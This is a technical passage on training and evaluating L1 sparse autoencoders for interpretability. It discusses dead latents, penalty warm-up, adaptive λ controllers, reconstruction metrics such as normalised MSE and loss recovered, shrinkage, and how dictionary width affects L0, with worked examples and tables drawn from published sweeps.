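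At the start of training, the decoder directions are random and the reconstruction error r is nearly as long as the activation. On Anthropic's scale, that length is about √d for a model with d dimensions, so if r points in no special direction, its projection onto a latent's decoder direction is roughly a standard normal variable. At λ = 5, training increases the latent's activation only if the projection exceeds 2.5, which happens on about 0.6% of inputs. On nearly every input where the latent is active, training therefore reduces its activation. The activation can fall to zero on every input, and ReLU then passes no gradient to the latent's encoder weights, so the latent has no direct way to recover.

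Warm-up lets latents learn useful directions while the penalty is still weak. A tenth of the way through a warm-up to λ = 5, the threshold is 0.25, and the projection onto a random direction exceeds it on about 40% of inputs. By the time λ reaches 5, many latents should point along real features, where their projections are much larger. These percentages are only a rough guide because real activations are not spread evenly over all directions.

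Anthropic's February 2024 notes give a similar account of the very wide SAEs in *Towards Monosemanticity*, where most latents fired extremely rarely. Nanda had found that these latents had almost identical encoder directions, while their decoder directions looked random. The team hypothesizes that training never found useful decoder directions for them. Whenever one activated, training would have pushed its encoder weights down, until most of the remaining weight lay on neurons that are always weakly active. Because the SAE subtracts a bias from its input, weights on those neurons act as an extra negative bias and keep the latent off.

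### Finding dead latents in the logs

A histogram of how often each latent fires, on a logarithmic axis, shows dead latents as a separate cluster at the far left. SAELens also logs a count of dead latents next to L0, MSE and explained variance. The count depends on how long a latent must go without firing to be counted as dead. Anthropic uses 10 million samples. A latent that fires once in 10 million tokens on average still has a 37% chance of not firing in that window, so some of the "dead" latents may only be rare. Counts over a single batch are much less reliable, as Chaudhry and colleagues point out.

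A sweep should record how many latents the SAE uses at each λ. If the SAE at λ = 3 uses all of its 16,384 latents and the one at λ = 10 uses only 6,000, the two differ in effective width as well as in λ.

If many latents are dead before the first training step, λ can't be the cause. In *On the Relationship Between Activation Outliers and Feature Death in Sparse Autoencoders*, Simon, Adams and Zou (2026) trace such deaths to a large mean activation. If the mean is large compared with the variation around it, a latent whose encoder row points away from the mean starts with a negative input to its ReLU on every token. They define γ as the length of the mean divided by the length of the vector of standard deviations. Over 100,000 samples, the expected share of latents that start dead is Φ(−4.26/γ), where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. This share is almost nothing at γ = 1 but about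 30% at γ = 8. They found γ = 8 in a middle layer of a protein model and γ below 1 in GPT-2.

Setting the decoder bias to the centre of the activations before training removes these deaths. Simon and colleagues worked mainly with TopK SAEs, but this formula concerns only the ReLU, and they report that the same fix helps ReLU SAEs. Large penalties and large learning rates can still kill latents that were alive at the start of training.

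### How far warm-up helps

*SynthSAEBench* reports no problem with dead latents in its L1 SAEs as long as λ was warmed up linearly. The test was fairly easy, though, because the SAEs had 4,096 latents for 16,384 features, and even the rarest feature was set to appear about 500 times per million samples. Many features of language are far rarer.

Anthropic's results on real language models are better evidence about large dictionaries. With a 5% warm-up and no resampling, fewer than 1% of latents were dead at the end of training. But the team changed several other parts of its training method at the same time, including the initialisation and the form of the penalty, and didn't test every change separately. Warm-up probably helped, but it's unclear how much.

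*Sparser, Faster, Lighter Transformer Language Models* (2026) applies an L1 penalty directly to a language model's neurons, without an SAE. Dead neurons seemed to appear very early in training, so one experiment omits the penalty for the first 5,000 steps and then raises it linearly over the next 5,000.

Chaudhry and colleagues argue that the problem, which they call feature starvation, has a more basic cause than a bad start. When decoder directions overlap strongly, a tiny change in the activation can cause a large change in the best L1 code, because similar latents can substitute for one another. A single-layer encoder can't reproduce such sudden changes unless its weights become very large. According to the paper, training instead pushes the unstable latents below the ReLU threshold, where they stay.

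To fix this, they add a second penalty on the squared activations, which limits how fast the best code can change, and give each latent its own L1 weight. They prove the limit for fixed weights. They also argue that latents die because the code is hard to follow, which is plausible, but they don't prove it.

The experiments don't resolve the question for ordinary L1 SAEs either, because they mainly compare the modified SAE with TopK SAEs trained without the usual measures against dead latents. On Pythia-70M at an L0 of about 32, 1.3% of the modified SAE's latents were dead, against 13.9% for TopK. At an L0 of about 16, the modified SAE had more dead latents than TopK, 6.6% against 2.3%. On Llama 3.1 8B, between 39% and 55% of the modified SAE's latents were still dead.

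The paper's explanation of the gains is also inconsistent. Its formula penalizes frequently active latents less, but its discussion credits the improvement to penalizing them more. Starvation may well be a risk when directions overlap strongly, but Anthropic's figure of under 1% is evidence that an L1 penalty does not always cause it.

### Adjusting λ during training

A grid spends many runs on finding one L0. *SynthSAEBench* needed SAEs of different kinds at the same L0, so its authors built a controller that adjusts λ while the SAE trains. For L1 SAEs, λ first warms up over a third of training. After that, the code multiplies λ by a factor m, which it updates after every batch:

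1. Smooth the measured L0, keeping 99% of the previous estimate and adding 1% of the new batch's value. The estimate then reflects roughly the last hundred batches.
2. Estimate how fast the smoothed L0 is changing, keeping 95% of the previous rate and adding 5% of the latest change.
3. Set the gain g. If L0 is already moving toward the target, g is 0.01, and otherwise it is 1.
4. Compute the step Δ = 0.0003 × g × tanh(10 × |smoothed L0 − target| / target). The tanh function levels off at 1, so no step can exceed 0.0003.
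5. Multiply m by 1 + Δ if the smoothed L0 is above the target, or by 1 − Δ if it is below. Keep m between 0.01 and 100.

Suppose the target L0 is 25 and the smoothed L0 is stuck at 30. The relative error is 0.2, tanh(2) is 0.96, and λ rises by about 0.029% per batch, or 34% over a thousand batches. Once L0 starts falling, the gain drops to 0.01, and λ rises only 0.3% over a thousand batches. If L0 stalls again before reaching 25, the gain returns to its full value.

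The gain is reduced because L0 responds to λ with a delay. A controller that stayed at full gain until L0 reached 25 would probably overshoot the target by a wide margin. *Sparse but Wrong* reports this problem when adjusting L0 automatically, and recommends starting with L0 too high and lowering it slowly. The warm-up in *SynthSAEBench* has a similar effect, since a weak penalty leaves many latents active at first.

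With this controller, *SynthSAEBench* could compare L1 and JumpReLU SAEs with other designs at L0 values from 15 to 45. The controller doesn't help choose among those values, and each run still produces only one point on the curve of L0 against reconstruction. Anyone using it should save the final value of λ × m, because the λ in the configuration file is no longer the coefficient applied to the penalty.

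*Step-Level Sparse Autoencoder for Reasoning Process Interpretation* (2026) also adjusts λ within fixed bounds according to a running average, but it targets the L1 term, the sum of latent activations. Holding that sum constant doesn't hold L0 constant, because shrinkage lowers the sum without switching latents off. For the neurons of Anthropic's four-layer model, raising λ from 2 to 10 divided L0 by 10 but the L1 term by only 2.4.

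TopK and BatchTopK SAEs need neither a grid over λ nor a controller, because the user sets L0 directly as k. BatchTopK lets the number of active latents vary between tokens and fixes only the average across a batch. Stevens notes in *Training SAEs* that BatchTopK must learn a cut-off for use after training, so that one input's code doesn't depend on the rest of its batch. L0 on new text can then drift from k.

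Fixing L0 doesn't prevent dead latents. *Towards mechanistic understanding in a data-driven weather model* (2025) trained SAEs with a fixed k and an extra loss to revive dead latents, but the sparser SAEs took much longer to revive them, and some of the sparsest still had dead latents when training ended.

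## Reading the curve of L0 against reconstruction

A sweep gives two numbers for each SAE, its L0 and a measure of its reconstruction error. On a plot with L0 on the horizontal axis and error on the vertical axis, each point is one SAE. Lower is better on both axes, so the best SAEs lie toward the bottom left.

### Dominated points and the frontier

One SAE dominates another if it has both a lower L0 and a lower error. The frontier is the set of SAEs that no other SAE dominates. You can rule out every SAE off the frontier from the plot alone, but you can't choose among those on it, because there a lower error always comes with a higher L0.

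The 2024 Gated SAE paper still has unusually complete tables. The runs below are the ordinary L1 SAEs that Rajamanoharan and colleagues trained as baselines, each with 196,608 latents, on the residual stream at layer 20 of Google's open language model Gemma-7B. "Loss increase" is the rise in the language model's next-token loss when the SAE's reconstruction replaces the original activation. The coefficients look tiny because the code divides the squared error by the number of dimensions and again by the mean norm.

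| λ | L0 | Loss increase | Latents alive | Dominated? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.00012 | 10.4 | 1.39 | 93% | no |
| 0.0001 | 13.8 | 1.08 | 97% | no |
| 0.00009 | 16.0 | 0.94 | 99% | no |
| 0.00007 | 21.3 | 0.73 | 99.6% | no |
| 0.00003 | 25.2 | 1.58 | 3% | yes |
| 0.00005 | 27.8 | 0.49 | 88% | no |
| 0.00003 | 39.1 | 0.61 | 36% | yes |
| 0.00004 | 46.4 | 0.35 | 99.9% | no |
| 0.00002 | 49.4 | 0.81 | 9% | yes |
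| 0.000015 | 50.3 | 0.68 | 9% | yes |
| 0.00001 | 124.8 | 0.39 | 12% | yes |

Every run on the frontier kept at least 88% of its latents alive, and every dominated run kept 36% or fewer. The run at λ = 0.00002 uses slightly more latents per token than the run at 0.00004 and does more than twice the damage, but it had only about 17,000 live latents, compared with 196,000 in the other run. Someone who had trained only those two might wrongly conclude that lowering λ hurts reconstruction.

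Points like these come from failed training runs, so a curve drawn through them doesn't show the trade-off between sparsity and error. The same is true of runs that stopped too early. It's better to retrain at that λ with a different seed or learning rate, or leave the point out. Here the dead latents appeared in the runs with weak penalties, so λ was probably not the cause. The learning rate also varied between 0.00075 and 0.001, and the paper describes latent death as unpredictable.

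If one run does only slightly worse than another, the difference may be noise. The same paper lists two L1 runs on the MLP output of layer 20 with identical λ, learning rate and width. One reached an L0 of 68.1 with 53% of its latents alive, and the other reached 75.6 with 66% alive.

Each frontier also applies to only one training method and one width. At an L0 of about 28 on the Gemma activations above, Gated SAEs raised the loss by about 0.24, roughly half as much as the L1 SAE did. Other changes to training can shift the whole curve even if the L1 penalty is kept. *Aligned Training* (Brzozowski and Chung, 2026) trained ReLU SAEs at four values of λ and three widths on Pythia-160M and Gemma-2-2B. Constraining each latent's encoder and decoder directions to have an inner product of one improved reconstruction at every sparsity level. With about 4,000 latents, around 20% were dead in the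 ordinary SAEs and almost none in the constrained ones, which probably explains part of the gain.

Gao and colleagues consider comparisons of error across widths unfair, since a wider dictionary makes low error easier to reach. They fitted a formula to TopK SAEs on GPT-4. With 131,072 latents, it gives a normalised error of 0.42 at 32 active latents and 0.37 at 64. With eight times as many latents, it gives 0.36 at 32 active latents. The exact numbers won't carry over to L1 SAEs, whose error fell more slowly with width in the same paper, but comparing their error across widths is unfair for the same reason.

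### Normalised MSE and explained variance

A raw MSE is hard to interpret because it depends on the scale of the activations. Normalised MSE divides it by the error of a reconstruction that always outputs the mean activation. Explained variance is one minus that ratio. If the MSE is 150 and the activations have a total variance of 600, the normalised MSE is 0.25 and the explained variance is 75%.

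Two details of the calculation can change the result a lot:

- **The baseline.** Some activations have a large mean. If the mean accounts for 90% of the average squared length, dividing by squared length instead of variance turns a normalised MSE of 0.25 into 0.025.
- **The order of averaging.** The usual formula averages the errors and the variances over tokens first, then divides. Take two tokens whose squared distances from the mean are 10 and 1,000, each with a squared error of 5. The usual formula gives an explained variance of 99%. Computing a ratio for each token and averaging the ratios gives 75%.

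*Analyzing Visual Aircraft Representations with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) uses explained variance for an L1 SAE on an image model because raw error depends on scale. The SAE scores 0.9978 on test images, a high score that can't be judged without the L0. The L1 penalty is 0.01 times the mean latent activation, with 8,192 latents and 768 dimensions. If the loss also averages the squared error over dimensions, this is equivalent to a coefficient of about 0.0009 with both terms summed. Unless the activations have very small norms, such a weak penalty would leave the code fairly dense, and a dense code reconstructs well almost automatically.

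Explained variance, like raw MSE, can hide errors when one direction carries most of the variance. If that direction's share is w and the SAE reconstructs it almost perfectly, the unexplained share of the variance in the other directions is the normalised MSE divided by 1 − w. In GPT-2, where w is 0.97, Delisle and Tan's TopK SAEs explained 99.6% of the total variance but left about 14% of the variance in the other directions unexplained.

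Leaving out the first token of each context sometimes fixes this. In Llama-3.1-8B it reduced the dominant direction's share from 97% to 3%, but in Qwen-2.5-7B the share stayed at 99.7%. It's safer to compute explained variance a second time with the dominant direction removed from both the activation and the reconstruction.

### Spliced loss and loss recovered

Spliced loss measures the damage to the language model itself. *Expander Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) describes a typical protocol, using 1,000 text sequences of 128 tokens that the SAE did not see in training. The model processes them three times, once untouched, once with the SAE's reconstruction in place of the activation, and once with the activation set to zero. Each run gives an average next-token loss, and the score is

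loss recovered = (ablated loss − spliced loss) / (ablated loss − original loss)

Loss recovered is 100% for the untouched model and 0% for the ablation. Suppose the original loss is 3.2 and the spliced loss is 3.4. If setting the activation to zero gives a loss of 12, the SAE recovers 8.6 of 8.8, or 97.7%. If the baseline instead replaces each activation with the mean activation and gives a loss of 5, the same SAE recovers 1.6 of 1.8, or 88.9%, even though it still raises the language model's loss by 0.2.

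Within one sweep on one layer and one text, the choice of baseline can't reorder the SAEs, because the score is just a rescaled spliced loss. Comparisons between layers or papers are another matter. These two L1 SAEs from Rajamanoharan and colleagues are both from layer 16 of Pythia-2.8B:

| Trained on | L0 | Original loss | Spliced loss | Zero-ablation loss | Loss recovered | Loss increase |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
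| Residual stream | 42.7 | 1.970 | 2.403 | 11.682 | 95.6% | 0.433 |
| MLP output | 35.9 | 1.970 | 1.980 | 2.010 | 74.0% | 0.011 |

The residual-stream SAE has a much better score than the MLP SAE, even though it increases the model's loss about 40 times as much. Zeroing the residual stream removes everything the model has computed so far, so almost any reconstruction looks good by comparison. Zeroing one layer's MLP output increases the loss by only 0.04.

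The score can also fall outside the range from 0 to 100%. One L1 SAE on the attention output of Gemma-7B's layer 27 scored 121% with an L0 that rounds to 0.0, so it was outputting little more than a constant. The paper's team found that replacing the activation at this site with its mean lowered the loss, and that the text they used differed from Gemma's training data. An SAE on Pythia's layer 16 attention output with an L0 of 0.3 scored −3.5%, slightly worse than replacing the activation with zeros.

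Anyone who publishes loss recovered should also give the raw loss increase, the ablated loss and the kind of ablation. The KL divergence between the model's original and spliced predictions is also useful where the spliced loss can fall below the original, because it measures how far the predictions moved and can't be negative.

Gao and colleagues criticise zero ablation for the same reason and suggest converting the spliced loss into the amount of compute needed to train a language model to that loss. Their TopK SAE with 16 million latents recovered 98.2% of GPT-4's loss relative to zero ablation, but with the SAE in place, GPT-4 did only as well as a model trained with 10% of its compute.

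Translating a loss increase into compute requires a scaling curve, which relates training compute to loss for a family of models. If loss is proportional to compute to the power −0.05, for example, a rise in loss from 3.2 to 3.4 corresponds to losing 70% of the training compute. Under the same assumption, the Gemma SAE with an L0 of 46.4 and 98% of the loss recovered corresponds to keeping about 8% of the compute. These figures are very sensitive to the exponent, because with −0.1 the rise from 3.2 to 3.4 corresponds to losing only 45%. The method works for any kind of SAE, but without a scaling curve for the model, the raw loss increase is more reliable.

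### Why MSE and spliced loss can disagree

MSE weights errors equally in every direction, but the later layers of the model are more sensitive to some directions than to others. Suppose each unit of squared error raises the loss by 0.001 in one direction and by 0.1 in another. One SAE has squared errors of 4 and 0.1 in these directions, and another has 1 and 1. The second SAE's MSE is about half as large (2 against 4.1), but it raises the loss about seven times as much (0.101 against 0.014).

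In practice the two measures often agree for SAEs of one kind. Gao and colleagues held L0 at 128 on GPT-2 small, varied only the number of latents, and found that the loss increase followed a clean power law in the normalised MSE. But the law differed between kinds of SAE. At the same MSE, TopK SAEs increased the model's loss less than ReLU SAEs did. Gao and colleagues also noted in an earlier version of the paper that the relation can break when the number of active latents changes after training.

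In an L1 sweep, both L0 and shrinkage change with λ, so a power law measured at fixed L0 doesn't guarantee that MSE and spliced loss will rank the runs the same way. Both metrics take little compute to measure.

When one direction dominates the activations, explained variance can be a poor guide to how much an SAE damages the language model. Delisle and Tan removed that direction before training TopK SAEs and added it back to the reconstruction afterward. At the same number of active latents, this reduced the damage to the language model by up to 44% in the affected models. In Qwen-2.5-7B it reduced the error outside the dominant direction by 33.9%, but that would raise the total explained variance only from 99.96% to about 99.98%, a difference too small to see on a plot.

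I'd give spliced loss more weight when the two measures conflict, since it reflects what the model does with the activation. But it can miss information that matters for a later analysis and barely affects next-token prediction on the chosen text. Neither measure shows that the latents are right. *Sparse but Wrong* gives an example with synthetic data, where a correct dictionary reconstructs worse than a trained one.

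### What λ measures on the curve

For an optimally trained SAE, λ is the steepness of the curve of average squared error, E, against the average sum of latent activations, A. It is not the steepness of the curve of E against L0, the average number of active latents. Training minimises E + λA, so at the minimum, a tiny change that lowers A by some amount must raise E by λ times that amount. Otherwise the loss could still fall.

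The four-feature example, with strengths 3, 1.2, 0.5 and 0.2, shows the difference. Each row compares two neighbouring values of λ.

| Change in λ | Fall in total activation | Rise in squared error | Rise per unit of activation | Rise per latent dropped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 to 0.6 | 0.7 | 0.27 | 0.39 | 0.27 |
| 0.6 to 1.2 | 0.8 | 0.70 | 0.88 | 0.70 |
| 1.2 to 3 | 1.5 | 2.97 | 1.98 | 2.97 |

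The rise per unit of activation always lies between the two coefficients. The rise per latent can fall outside that range, and it is almost as large as the higher λ in the last row only by coincidence.

The same reasoning gives a test for under-trained runs. Let λ₁ be the smaller coefficient and λ₂ the larger. If each SAE is the best possible for its own λ, neither can have a lower loss than the other at the other's coefficient. Combining the two conditions gives

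λ₁ ≤ (E₂ − E₁) / (A₁ − A₂) ≤ λ₂

If the middle value falls clearly outside these limits, at least one of the runs has not reached its minimum. An equivalent check is to evaluate each finished SAE's loss at its neighbour's λ. If its loss there is lower than that of the SAE trained at that λ, the neighbour's run has not reached its minimum. E and A must be computed with the same conventions as the training loss. Small violations may be noise.

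The L1 penalty is proportional to activation, so strong latents add more to the loss than weak ones. In the example at λ = 1.2, the latent with activation 2.4 adds 2.88 and the one with activation 0.6 adds 0.72. A penalty on the count would add the same amount, μ, for each active latent and keep any feature whose squared strength is greater than μ. L1 keeps features stronger than λ/2, so in this simple case it selects the same features as a count penalty of μ = λ²/4, and doubling λ has the same effect on selection as quadrupling μ. For a JumpReLU SAE that penalises the count, the coefficient does correspond to a slope against L0, as long as training finds the minimum.

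Equal steps in λ therefore need not produce equal steps in L0. Rajamanoharan and colleagues report an unusually clean L1 sweep on the MLP output of layer 16 in Pythia-2.8B. All six SAEs had 196,608 latents and the same learning rate, and more than 99% of the latents in each were alive.

| λ | L0 | Loss recovered (zero ablation) | Loss increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.000075 | 11.2 | 65.9% | 0.0137 |
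| 0.000045 | 22.0 | 70.7% | 0.0117 |
| 0.00004 | 29.0 | 72.8% | 0.0109 |
| 0.000035 | 35.9 | 74.0% | 0.0105 |
| 0.00003 | 54.9 | 76.5% | 0.0094 |
| 0.000025 | 79.8 | 78.4% | 0.0087 |

From the second row down, λ falls by the same 0.000005 each time. L0 rises by 7.0, 6.9, 19.0 and 24.9.

### Elbows

Many people look for an elbow, the point where the curve bends and extra active latents start to improve accuracy much less. A common rule is to draw a straight line between the two ends of the curve and pick the point farthest from that line. However, the chosen point depends on the axes and on how far the sweep extends.

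The elbow of the curve, taken as the point farthest from the straight line joining its endpoints, depends on the axis scales and the range of the sweep. Suppose the error halves every time L0 quadruples, and the runs span L0 = 10 to L0 = 200. The elbow is at an L0 of about 53 on linear axes and about 37 with L0 on a logarithmic axis. With both axes logarithmic, the curve is a straight line and has no elbow. Extending the sweep to L0 = 400 moves the elbow on linear axes from about 53 to about 81, even though the existing SAEs haven't changed.

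The Pythia sweep gives a slightly clearer result. The elbow in the plot of loss recovered against L0 is at L0 = 29.0 whether the L0 axis is linear or logarithmic. But that point lies 3.7 percentage points above the line joining the ends on the linear axis, and only 0.9 above it on the logarithmic axis. The logarithmic plot is close to straight, with each doubling of L0 recovering roughly another 4.4 points. With one run per λ, a bend of 0.9 points is weak evidence that L0 = 29 is special.

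Changing the baseline of loss recovered only stretches the vertical axis, so it doesn't move an elbow found this way. Taking the logarithm of the error moves the elbow because it changes the shape of the curve.

The dense end of a sweep can be especially misleading because, as Gao and colleagues note, reconstruction becomes trivial as the number of active latents approaches the number of dimensions. In *Rethinking Evaluation of Sparse Autoencoders through the Representation of Polysemous Words*, Minegishi, Furuta and colleagues (2025) swept λ for ReLU SAEs with 24,576 latents on layer 4 of GPT-2 small. As expected, L0 fell and MSE rose as λ grew. But they report an L0 of 531 for their ReLU SAE, presumably at the default λ of 0.05, which is about 69% of the 768 dimensions in GPT-2 small's activations.

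Including an SAE that dense in a sweep would pull the elbow toward higher L0, even though it has little in common with an SAE that uses 30 latents per token. It's better to choose an acceptable range of L0 first and then look at the slope within it. In the Pythia sweep, going from 29.0 to 54.9 latents lowers the loss increase by 0.0015, and the user can decide whether that is worth inspecting 26 more latents on every token.

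### Omission and shrinkage

Two L1 SAEs can have the same reconstruction error for different reasons. One may omit features, while the other includes them but underestimates their strengths (shrinkage). In the four-feature example, shrinkage accounts for 87% of the squared error at λ = 0.6, 71% at 1.2 and 57% at 3, and omitted features account for the rest.

An L1 curve understates how well the chosen latents could reconstruct the input, because its vertical axis shows only the total error, which includes error from incorrect latent strengths. At λ = 1.2, the curve has an error of 1.01 with two active latents, but the same two latents with correct strengths would give an error of 0.29.

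In this orthonormal case, shrinkage adds λ²/4 to the squared error for each active latent, or L0 × λ²/4 in total. With λ = 5 on Anthropic's scale, an L0 of 40 and 768 dimensions, shrinkage would add 250 to the squared error, about a third of a typical activation's squared length. The latents in a trained SAE overlap and can compensate for one another, so this estimate could be well off.

To estimate the split in a trained SAE, one can refit the values of the active latents, as Gao and colleagues did in their test for shrinkage, and plot the refitted SAE as a second point at the same L0. On GPT-2 small, refitting noticeably improved both the MSE and the spliced loss of their ReLU SAEs, but it closed only part of the gap to TopK. The remaining gap must come from which latents were active and from the dictionary itself. (Refitting also corrects ordinary encoder errors, so the improvement isn't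 all due to shrinkage.)

A check that takes less compute is the relative reconstruction bias, γ, from Rajamanoharan and colleagues. It is the average squared length of the reconstruction divided by the average inner product of the reconstruction with the original. Dividing every reconstruction by γ gives the lowest error possible with a single scaling factor, and γ below 1 indicates shrinkage. On the frontier of the Gemma sweep above, γ rose from 0.77 at an L0 of 10.4 to 0.87 at 46.4, so the sparser SAEs shrank their reconstructions more.

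Rescaling by a single factor can't fully undo a constant subtraction. In the four-feature example at λ = 1.2, γ is also 0.77. Dividing by it turns activations of 2.4 and 0.6 into 3.1 and 0.78, but the true strengths are 3 and 1.2. The error falls from 1.01 to 0.48, which is still well above 0.29. A γ near 1 also isn't a sign of quality by itself. Most of the dominated Gemma runs had values close to 1 even though nearly all their latents were dead, and one had 2.18.

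A high λ may also produce a worse dictionary, which refitting can't repair. Rajamanoharan and colleagues discarded the encoders of trained SAEs and used a stronger search to choose a fixed number of latents per token from each dictionary. With 30 latents per token, the best L1 dictionary came from an SAE trained at an L0 of about 100. Even with 10, dictionaries trained at an L0 near 100 did better than those trained near 10. The team cautions that ordinary L1 SAEs have many very weak activations, which inflate L0 and might exaggerate the effect.

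## Why the same L0 can mean different things in different runs

Two SAEs can have the same L0 without being equally sparse in any useful sense. If their dictionaries differ in width, they lie on different curves of L0 against reconstruction error. Even at the same width, very different patterns of activity can give the same L0, because L0 is an average over tokens. Both problems affect anyone who chooses λ to match a published L0.

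### Adding latents at constant λ

Adding latents without changing λ can push L0 in either direction. Suppose all feature directions are perpendicular, as in the four-feature example, and a narrow dictionary lacks a latent for a feature that appears with strength s on a fraction p of tokens. If s is greater than λ/2, adding a latent for this feature raises L0 by p and lowers the squared error from s² to λ²/4 on the tokens where the feature appears. Adding a thousand such latents, each active on one token in a thousand, raises L0 by one.

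New latents can also replace existing ones. For example, two features might often appear together, each with strength 3. If λ is 1, using a separate latent for each gives activations of 2.5, a squared error of 0.5 and a total loss of 5.5. Using one latent for the pair gives an activation of 3.74, a squared error of 0.25 and a total loss of 3.99. A wide dictionary has room for this latent, which is useful only when both features appear, but a narrow one may not. On tokens with both features, the shared latent lowers L0 by one and halves the squared error.

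The lowest achievable loss can't rise with width, because a wider SAE could copy the narrower one and leave its extra latents off. L0 has no such guarantee, because it isn't part of the L1 loss.

The clearest measured case comes from *Gemma Scope* (Lieberum, Rajamanoharan and colleagues, 2024), an open collection of JumpReLU SAEs for Google's Gemma 2 models. It includes SAEs of six widths, from 16,384 to 524,288 latents, trained with matching coefficients on the residual stream at layer 20 of the 9B model. At a coefficient of 0.0006, L0 was about 50 across these widths, but reconstruction at a given L0 improved with width. An L0 of 50 means that the average latent fires on about one token in 330 in the narrowest SAE and about one in 10,500 in the widest.

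L0 may not be as stable for L1 SAEs, because merging two latents changes an L1 penalty by a different amount than it changes an L0 penalty. Anthropic reports that the loss of its L1 SAEs consistently fell as width grew, but also warns that L0 can be unstable. In the earlier example, a narrower SAE trained for longer had a 30% lower L0 but almost the same L1 term, so its average active latent must have been about 43% stronger. Either the wider SAE had many activations close to zero, or it divided nearly the same total activation among more latents.

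Minegishi and colleagues held λ at 0.05 for ReLU SAEs on GPT-2 small and varied the width from 8 to 128 times the activation's dimension. They plotted a normalised L0. If that means L0 divided by width, the plotted value can fall even when the number of active latents rises, so the plot is little help in predicting L0 at a new width.

### A scaling law in width and L0

The formula that Gao and colleagues fitted to TopK SAEs on GPT-4 gives the normalised MSE for n latents with k active per token. With natural logarithms, it is

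exp(−0.50 + 0.26 log k − 0.017 log n − 0.042 log k log n) + exp(−1.32 − 0.085 log k)

The first term shrinks as the dictionary gets wider. The second doesn't depend on n, so it is the error that would remain at any width. The formula gives these values:

| L0 | 32,768 latents | 131,072 latents | 1,048,576 latents | Error that remains at any width |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 32 | 0.47 | 0.42 | 0.36 | 0.20 |
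| 64 | 0.43 | 0.37 | 0.31 | 0.19 |
| 128 | 0.39 | 0.34 | 0.28 | 0.18 |

An SAE with 131,072 latents needs an L0 of about 48 to match the error of one with 32,768 latents at an L0 of 128. Doubling the number of latents reduces the formula's first term more at a higher L0, by about 11% at an L0 of 32 and 14% at 128. The formula holds only while L0 is far below the number of dimensions.

These numbers come from SAEs trained until the error stopped improving, which takes longer for wide dictionaries. Gao and colleagues found that the number of tokens needed grew with width n, roughly as n^0.6 for GPT-2 small and n^0.65 for GPT-4. An SAE eight times as wide would need 3.5 to 3.9 times as many tokens. The largest learning rate that still converged fell as 1/√n, which is a factor of 2.8 for the same change in width. If SAEs of two widths are trained on the same number of tokens at the same learning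 rate, part of the difference between them may come from training rather than width. This also applies to an L1 sweep over several widths.

### Why a narrow dictionary may need a lower L0

*Sparse but Wrong* tests the effect of width on synthetic data with 50 features, where the true L0 is 11. An SAE with 50 latents recovers the features best at an L0 of 11. BatchTopK SAEs with only 25 latents, trained on the same data, do best near an L0 of 7.6.

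The figure of 7.6 follows from which features fit in the dictionary. The features become steadily rarer, from a firing probability of 0.345 for the first to 0.05 for the last. An SAE with 25 latents should reduce its error most by learning the 25 most frequent features. If each latent fires exactly when its feature is present, L0 equals the sum of those features' firing probabilities. Half the features account for 69% of the total because they are the common half. (The printed probabilities actually sum to about 6.8 for the first 25 features and 9.9 for all 50. The paper's figures are both about 11% higher, so the ratio is the same.)

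Even at an L0 of 7.6, the narrow SAE's latents mixed in parts of the features that had no latent of their own. This mixing was worse at lower and higher L0 values.

The same reasoning should carry over to L1 SAEs, except that the L1 loss favors features by a different criterion. When features are perpendicular, a new latent lowers the loss by p(s − λ/2)², so a rare, strong feature can reduce it more than a common, weak one. Nobody knows the full list of features in a language model, so this calculation can't give a target L0, but it does suggest that a target found at one width is probably too low for a much wider dictionary.

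### Holding λ or L0 fixed

In the synthetic example, the same λ would suit both widths. If the features are perpendicular and all stronger than λ/2, each latent fires when its feature is present, so L0 is 7.6 with 25 latents and 11 with 50. Fixing L0 at 11 would make the narrow SAE activate 3.4 too many latents per token, and fixing it at 7.6 would make the wide SAE leave out features it has latents for.

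Real dictionaries are more complicated, since a wide SAE may use its extra latents for combinations of features. Lieberum and colleagues think it's plausible that the sparsity penalty encourages this. A fixed λ is still a sensible first guess when only the width changes. It also lets you compare widths by training loss, as Anthropic does. Losses at different values of λ aren't comparable.

Matching L0 makes more sense when the main burden of using the SAE is the number of latents someone has to inspect per token. But a wider SAE still has an advantage at equal L0, because its active latents come from a longer list. Specifying which 32 latents are active takes about 426 bits with 131,072 latents and 522 bits with eight times as many. Gao and colleagues object to comparing error across widths because of this looser bottleneck in wider SAEs.

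Users of released SAEs often have to choose by L0. Google's *gemma scope 2 4b it* collection labels SAEs by layer, width and an L0 band such as "small". *Announcing Gemma Scope 2* recommends a width of 262,000 and an L0 of about 30 to 60 for most people looking for features tied to particular behaviours. That recommendation doesn't necessarily apply to a 16,000-latent L1 SAE on another model.

### What the mean hides

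L1 and JumpReLU SAEs activate different numbers of latents on different tokens. An SAE with a mean L0 of 60 could activate 60 latents on every token, as a TopK SAE does, or 35 on most tokens and several hundred on a few.

A few latents can also fire very often. In *Jumping Ahead*, Rajamanoharan, Lieberum and colleagues (2024) found that fewer than 0.06% of latents in JumpReLU SAEs with about 131,000 latents were active on more than 10% of tokens. That allows up to 78 such latents, and 50 latents that each fire on a fifth of tokens would add 10 to L0. These frequent latents tended to be harder to interpret, though less so in sparser SAEs. Gated SAEs had fewer of them, so SAEs with the same L0 can have different numbers of frequent latents.

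In Gao and colleagues' TopK SAEs on GPT-2 small, the two densest latents tracked position in the context and were active on about 40% and 35% of tokens. A third, active on about 30%, responded strongly to the first token, but most of its activations were weak, occurred on other tokens and seemed meaningless. A latent for repetitive text was active on about 20%. Together these four add about 1.25 to L0, which is about 1% of an L0 of 128 but 4% of an L0 of 32.

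Two runs with the same L0 can differ in how many of their activations are very weak. In *Quick Thoughts on Scaling Monosemanticity*, Burget (2024) contrasts a rule of thumb of 20 to 100 active latents with Anthropic's SAEs on Claude 3 Sonnet, for which Anthropic reported only an average below 300. He read the published plots as showing that only the stronger activations could be trusted, and that these were a small fraction of the total. Joseph Bloom replied that the weak ones may contribute little to reconstruction, and that the right L0 might also depend on model size or context length. He suggested studying the effect of removing weak activations after training.

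In this example with invented numbers, two SAEs of the same width each have a mean L0 of 60. The inputs have 768 dimensions and a mean norm of √768.

| | SAE A | SAE B |
|---|---|---|
| Active latents per token | 50 on 25% of tokens, 60 on 50%, 70 on 25% | 35 on 60% of tokens, 70 on 30%, 180 on 10% |
| Mean L0 | 60 | 60 |
| Median | 60 | 35 |
| Dense latents | 4, each active on 25% of tokens | 20, each active on 80% of tokens |
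| Their contribution to mean L0 | 1 | 16 |
| Mean L0 without the dense latents | 59 | 44 |
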